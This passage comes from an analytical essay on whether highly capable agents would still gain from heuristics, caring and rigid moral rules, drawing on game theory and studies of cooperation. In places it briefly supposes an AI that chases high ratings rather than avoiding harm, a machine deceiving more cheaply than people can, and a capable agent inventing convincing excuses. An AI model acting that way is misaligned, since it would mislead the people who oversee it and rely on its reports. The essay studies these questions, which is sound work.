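But if the system learned from the same examples to aim for high ratings, as Wentworth expected, it would avoid stabbing people only as long as stabbing them led to bad ratings. A faulty principle can do harm everywhere, rather than only in the situations where a particular shortcut applies. Saving storage by using a principle is therefore worthwhile only if the agent has learned the right one.

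The work on arithmetic makes Tyre's picture of GPT-4 as a pile of heuristics more plausible than it was in 2023, although Nikankin and colleagues studied other models and only one kind of task. They also cite others' work on a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, apparently by combining many heuristics. Wentworth's claim is therefore too strong if "general" means able to do many different things, because a system with enough storage and training can cover a wide range of tasks with overlapping rules.

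His claim is more convincing for problems unlike any the agent has seen. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with ten-digit numbers, but long multiplication works on them unchanged. Tyre didn't know how well heuristics could work without much search, and guessed that an intelligence beyond the human level would do more modelling and planning than people do.

A language model that writes out its working can combine a general principle with shortcuts. It can multiply ten-digit numbers by following the school procedure and recalling each single-digit product from memory. It then needs shortcuts for only 100 products instead of 10²⁰.

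## Would an agent able to calculate its advantage still gain from caring and keeping rules?

People try to judge whether a friend or business partner is honest, and they may withdraw their trust if they notice him calculating his advantage. Habits such as loyalty and promise-keeping may therefore be useful for reasons that don't apply to shortcuts in arithmetic, where the problem stays the same whatever method someone uses to solve it.

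In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre thought that caring about one's friends can compete with lying and calculating personal advantage because lying and calculating take a lot of thought, and other people can catch those who do them badly. He supposed that people with enough computational capacity would do much more of both.

Lying takes effort because a liar has to keep his stories consistent. If he tells ten friends ten different stories, 45 pairs of friends could compare them, and 100 friends make 4,950 pairs. An honest person has only one story to remember. Few people could keep track of 4,950 pairs, but a computer easily could, so this reason for honesty gets weaker as an agent's capacity grows.

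The risk of getting caught may not fall, though. Suppose lying to a friend would gain someone $100, but getting caught would end the friendship, which would be as bad as losing $5,000. The lie is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 2%. Extra capacity might help the liar lower that chance from 5% to 1%, but friends with the same extra capacity could spot more contradictions and push it back up to 5%. Greater capacity favours lying only if it helps liars more than it helps the people trying to detect lies.

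Tyre's example also works better as a claim about evolution than about individuals. If humans had evolved with far greater capacity, caring might have become a weaker motive. But a woman who already cares about her friends wouldn't necessarily start deceiving them if she could think faster. Caring is a shortcut because it spares her from calculating what she herself would gain or lose, but it is also a goal, so she might use the extra thought to help her friends better.

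### How much more capable must a deceiver be?

Game theorists call a simple contest of this kind matching pennies. In each round, one player decides whether to lie and the other decides whether to check. The checker wins if she checks a lie or accepts a true statement, and otherwise the liar wins. If both choose at random, each wins half the time.

Theorists can study the effect of capacity by treating the players as finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. An automaton's current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* surveys games between automata with different numbers of states. A large enough automaton can learn to predict a smaller one and win nearly every round in the long run. But if the smaller one has *n* states, the larger needs more than about 2ⁿ, which is about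 a billion for *n* = 30. If the larger one's size grows more slowly than any exponential of the smaller one's, its advantage disappears, because the smaller one can follow a random sequence of moves that is too long for the larger one to learn.

A moderate lead in capacity therefore isn't enough for a deceiver to win consistently in this game. Real deception differs because a friend can also look for evidence outside the game, and few people choose at random when to tell the truth. But the result supports the objection that success at deception depends on the gap between the deceiver's capacity and the detector's.

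### What if everyone knows when the relationship will end?

In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, two traders exchange goods once a week for 100 weeks. Each can send good products (cooperate) or shoddy ones (defect). If both cooperate, each earns $3 that week, and if both defect, each earns $1. If only one defects, the defector earns $4 and the other earns nothing.

In the last week, neither trader has future business to protect, so each earns $1 more by defecting whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so neither expects a reward in week 100 for cooperating in week 99, and both defect in week 99 as well. The same argument applies to every earlier week. Two perfect calculators therefore defect from the start and earn $100 each, although they could have earned $300 each by cooperating throughout.

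An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Neyman notes that every equilibrium of this game leads to defection in every round, yet people in experiments sometimes cooperate. He adds that just writing down the number of possible strategies for 100 rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. But the argument for defection takes only a few lines, so an agent doesn't have to be a powerful reasoner to follow it.

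Limits on the players can make cooperation possible again. To defect only in week 100, an automaton has to count the weeks, which takes 100 states. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, takes only two. If each trader's automaton can have at most 99 states, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, because neither can wait until the last week to defect, and defecting in week 99 gains $1 that week but loses $2 the next.

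In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that cooperation is possible even for automata with more than enough states to count the rounds. For any whole number *k*, a long enough game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff for full cooperation. This holds if the number of states in each automaton is between the *k*th root and the *k*th power of the number of rounds. For *k* = 10, the average payoff is within 10 cents of the traders' $3.

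Papadimitriou and Yannakakis took this further in 1994. As Russell and Subramanian summarise the theorem, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is an automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

These larger automata have enough states to count to the last round. The usual construction prevents this by making them follow a pattern of moves so complicated that it takes all their states. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such a pattern would collapse if the players sometimes made mistakes.

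Greater capacity can remove this kind of cooperation. Neyman shows that once every automaton has more states than a certain exponential in the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players, so the traders go back to defecting throughout. An automaton that remembered every move its partner had made in a 100-round game would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, but 100 bits of memory, or 13 bytes, can be in that many states. The comparison is rough, because a short program can't use those states in every possible way, but it suggests that this limit on memory would protect cooperation between computers only in games with far more rounds than they have bits of memory.

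An agent of unlimited capacity could still cooperate with a weaker partner, because Neyman's more general theorem limits the size of only the smaller automaton. Cooperation is not certain, however, because constant defection is also an equilibrium.

Limits on thinking don't always help cooperation. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied players who choose automata to play for them. Each player wants the highest average payoff and, among equally good automata, prefers the one with the fewest states. He showed that cooperation can't be the outcome of a solution of his game. If both players always cooperate, neither ever uses the state in which it would punish defection. Each would remove that state to have one fewer, and the other could then defect without punishment.

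Perfect calculators can also cooperate if they are unsure about each other. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma (1982)* attributes cooperation to incomplete information about the players' options, motives or behaviour. Suppose one trader thinks there is a 5% chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise expects him to defect every week. If she defects throughout, she earns $103 from a tit-for-tat player and $100 from a defector. If she plays tit-for-tat, she earns $300 and $99 respectively, so tit-for-tat earns her about $9 more on average. A few partners who cooperate without calculating can give a calculating trader good reason to cooperate for most of the game, however fast she thinks.

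### When it pays not to look

Caring might also be an advantage because other people can see it. The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that emotions such as love commit people to behaving well when it isn't in their interest. If others can recognise the emotion, they can safely trust the person who has it.

Cheats, however, would gain by imitating the signs. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* describes the answer shared by Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer, that moral emotions produce displays that are hard to fake. But the study found no sign that people could pick out defectors after a short conversation. Sincere feelings can also change, so someone in love today might leave tomorrow.

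*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) assumes instead that others can tell whether someone is considering what they would give up by cooperating. In its "envelope game", the first player can open an envelope to learn how large the temptation to defect is before deciding whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

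A courier who carries sealed parcels for a jeweller is in much the same position. She earns $100 for each delivery, and after each one the jeweller has a 90% chance of having another parcel for her. If she stays honest, she can therefore expect to earn $1,000 in total. Nine parcels in ten contain items she could sell for $200, and one in ten contains a necklace she could sell for $5,000.

If the courier steals a parcel without looking inside, she can expect to get $680, so she does better to stay honest. If she looks and finds the necklace, stealing it gets her $5,000, far more than the job is worth. Suppose the jeweller gains $100 from each delivery but loses $5,000 if the necklace disappears. A courier who stole only necklaces would cost him an average of $410 per parcel, so he should fire anyone who breaks a seal, even if she then delivers the parcel.

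If he follows that policy, the courier should leave the seals alone. She expects $1,000 if she never looks, but only $680 if she opens the first parcel and, knowing that she will lose the job anyway, steals whatever is inside. In general, if cooperation earns *a* per round, the relationship continues with probability *w*, and the temptation is *c*ₗ with probability *p* and otherwise *c*ₕ, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

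*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.

A player who looks will stay honest only if *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least as large as the bigger temptation, *c*ₕ. Not looking therefore matters most when temptations are usually small but occasionally enormous. If the jeweller's business had a 0.99 probability of continuing, the job would be worth $10,000, so the courier would have no reason to steal even the necklace, and the jeweller needn't care whether she looked.

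This result doesn't depend on how much effort thinking takes. A courier who could value any necklace instantly would still do better to leave the parcels sealed. Good's Principle, which favours accepting free information, doesn't apply to her, because looking would lose her the jeweller's trust. Good's proof assumes that observing evidence leaves the available acts and their payoffs unchanged.

An agent able to calculate its advantage gains extra trust by not calculating only if others can tell that it hasn't. Hoffman and colleagues mention that people who deliberate take longer to respond, and that their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster. A machine could finish the calculation in a microsecond and show none of these signs, so it would need some other way to prove that it hadn't calculated, perhaps by letting others inspect its program.

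The game doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since constant defection is always an equilibrium. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that learn or evolve, starting from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, and others on defection. In still others, some players looked and some didn't, but all cooperated.

The game also does not favour thoughtlessness in general. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that voters want a politician to consider carefully how many people a war would kill, but not how the war would affect her chances of re-election. A caring agent could therefore use all its capacity to work out how best to help, provided it ignored the cost to itself.

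### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two economic games. Before deciding whether to cooperate, people in the first game could check exactly how much it would cost them. In the second, the experimenters measured how long people spent considering the cost. When others could observe how they decided, people were less likely to check the cost and quicker to cooperate. Those who cooperated without calculating also proved more trustworthy.

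Jordan and colleagues conclude that saving mental effort is not the only reason people cooperate without calculating. Their comparison of watched and unwatched choices supports this. Checking the cost takes the same effort in both cases, so an audience should make no difference if people skip the check only to save effort.

In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated and extended this work in online experiments with preregistered hypotheses. They planned for 1,306 people to make the first decision in each experiment, with half of them observed. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to the person who had made that decision. They again found that not checking the cost of helping signalled trustworthiness, but the evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed.

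The effect did not extend to people who punished someone else's bad behaviour. This fits poorly with another suggestion by Hoffman and colleagues, that anger is useful because it leads people to punish without considering what they might lose. Engeler and Raihani had pointed out that punishment harms someone, so observers may prefer a punisher who thinks first. They tested whether punishers seemed more trustworthy if they thought about the effect on the other person, but the results were inconclusive.

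### Kindness as a default

Another explanation is that people cooperate without thinking because cooperation usually benefits them and thinking takes effort. Adam Bear and David Rand modelled this in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). Their simulated agents sometimes met a partner only once and sometimes met one who could return favours. An agent could either act on intuition, without knowing which situation it was in, or deliberate to find out. The effort of deliberating varied from one occasion to the next.

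In the simulations, evolution led to one of two types of agent. One always defected without deliberating. The other cooperated by default but defected when it deliberated and found that its partner couldn't reciprocate, so deliberation only ever reduced cooperation.

Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 4. In a one-off meeting, an agent always keeps that point by defecting. In a continuing relationship, each partner ends up with 3 points if both cooperate and nothing otherwise. If 60% of meetings belong to continuing relationships, an agent that cooperates by default gains an average of 0.4 points per meeting by deliberating, so it should deliberate whenever the effort lowers its payoff by less than that. If greater capacity made deliberation effortless, the agent would deliberate every time. It would stop helping strangers it would never meet again, but would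 still cooperate in every continuing relationship.

Kristian Ove Myrseth and Conny Wollbrant objected in 2016 that the agents in Bear and Rand's model help only when helping benefits them in the long run, so the model can't explain genuine altruism. Bear and Rand replied that evolution can favour a kind motive because it usually benefits the person who has it, even if that person isn't thinking about the benefit.

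In 2017, Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen used a more general model to show that evolution can also produce the opposite type, which defects by default and cooperates after deliberating. This can happen in the example if only 20% of meetings continue. Defecting is then the better default, and deliberating lets an agent identify the relationships in which cooperation is worthwhile. If everyone else deliberates, an agent gains an average of 0.6 by doing the same, before subtracting the effort. If the effort never offsets more than 0.5 of that gain, everyone should deliberate every time, so easier thinking has made cooperation possible.

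In Bear and Rand's model, the usefulness of default kindness depends on how much effort thinking takes, and cooperation between automata depends on limited memory, so more capacity can weaken either. In the envelope game and the 1982 model, cooperation depends on what the players know about each other, so faster thinking alone doesn't remove it.

### Would an archangel need moral rules?

The same question applies to moral rules such as "keep your promises." Under consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best consequences, but finding it can take a lot of knowledge and thought.

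In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined two extreme characters. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, so he works out the best action each time and needs no rules. The "prole" can't reason this way and depends on intuitions and simple rules learned from others. Hare thought that people resemble each of them to different degrees at different times. He argued that people should choose their rules by careful reasoning when they have time, then generally follow them under pressure, which lets them use the results of that reasoning without repeating it.

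The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that any real agent could do the archangel's calculations. In his 1986 lecture "The Moral First Aid Manual", he argued that nobody can trace all the consequences of an action. He asked whether the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was good or bad, since it might have prevented worse accidents later. People who have to act in time therefore need something like a first aid manual, with rules for when to stop deliberating.

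Dennett also considered how a philosophy department might choose its PhD students. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as a search for an equilibrium among decision procedures, and they agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. If 500 people apply and each application takes three hours to read properly, reading them all would take 1,500 hours. Spending five minutes on each and then fully reading the 40 that look best would take about 162 hours, though it might miss a brilliant student with a dull first page.

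A capable machine could read all 500 applications in a minute, so it wouldn't need that shortcut. But greater capacity brings an agent closer to the archangel's reasoning than to his knowledge, and the machine still couldn't tell which applicant would lose interest in the third year or meet the right collaborator in the fourth. It could sample possible futures, as the driver did when choosing between a bridge and a tunnel, but its answer would be only as good as its knowledge of how likely each one was.

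Rules can also protect an agent from its own bad judgment. Suppose breaking a promise is really justified in 1% of cases, and an agent judges each case correctly 95% of the time. It will rightly break about 1% of its promises and wrongly break about 5%, so 84% of its exceptions will be mistakes. The agent should keep every promise unless a justified exception does over five times as much good as a wrongful one does harm. If its judgment were 99.9% accurate, only 9% of its exceptions would be mistakes, and the strict rule would usually be worse than judging each case.

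So this argument for rules gets weaker if greater capacity brings better judgment, but more capable agents may not have better judgment. An agent that wants to break a promise may exaggerate the benefits of breaking it, and thinking longer may only give it more reasons to do what it already wanted. Hare stipulated that the archangel has no such weaknesses, but a real agent may have them, and may not be able to detect its own bias because it would be checking with the same biased judgment.

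### What if others can't check the reasons?

Even an agent with perfect judgment might need rules if others couldn't verify its judgment. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, give the example of two roommates who could either clean when they think it is their turn or follow a fixed schedule. The first arrangement lets a roommate who is ill or overworked skip a turn, but it also lets a lazy one pretend to be overworked. Under a fixed schedule, nobody has to judge whether the excuse is true.

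The model is a game in which people first decide whether to contribute to a shared task, and others then decide whether to trust them. Some people face genuine hardship that makes contributing wasteful. A flexible norm lets anyone who seems to have a good excuse keep the others' trust, while under a rigid norm only those who contribute are trusted. People also differ in patience, and more patient people will give up more now to protect their reputation.

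In one example population, every degree of patience is equally common and one person in five faces hardship. Contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 normally and by 2 under hardship, and benefits others by 0.75. A person who trusts someone gives up 1 and gets back 2 if the other reciprocates, so trust is worthwhile only if at least half of those trusted reciprocate. If a false excuse works 40% of the time, only 30% of those with an accepted excuse would reciprocate under the flexible norm, and the norm collapses. Under the rigid norm, 70% of those who contribute would reciprocate, so cooperation survives.

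In this example, the rigid norm is wasteful because the most patient third of people contribute even under hardship, losing 2 while others gain only 0.75. The flexible norm avoids this waste. If false excuses never worked, 50% of those with an excuse would repay trust, which is just enough to sustain the flexible norm.

The rule in this model is a shortcut in that people who follow it ignore apparent excuses. They do this because excuses are hard to verify, not because they find thinking difficult. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict more flexibility where people trust each other or can check the facts. They point out that women in late pregnancy often get a seat on public transport, while women in early pregnancy, whose needs are similar but less visible, rarely do.

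Greater capacity could therefore make moral rules either more useful or less useful. If the people who rely on an agent could check its reasons, it could break a promise for a good reason and keep their trust. But if only the agent became more capable, it could also invent more convincing excuses. People would then have more reason to demand that it keep its promises without exception, and an agent that wanted their trust would have more reason to agree.
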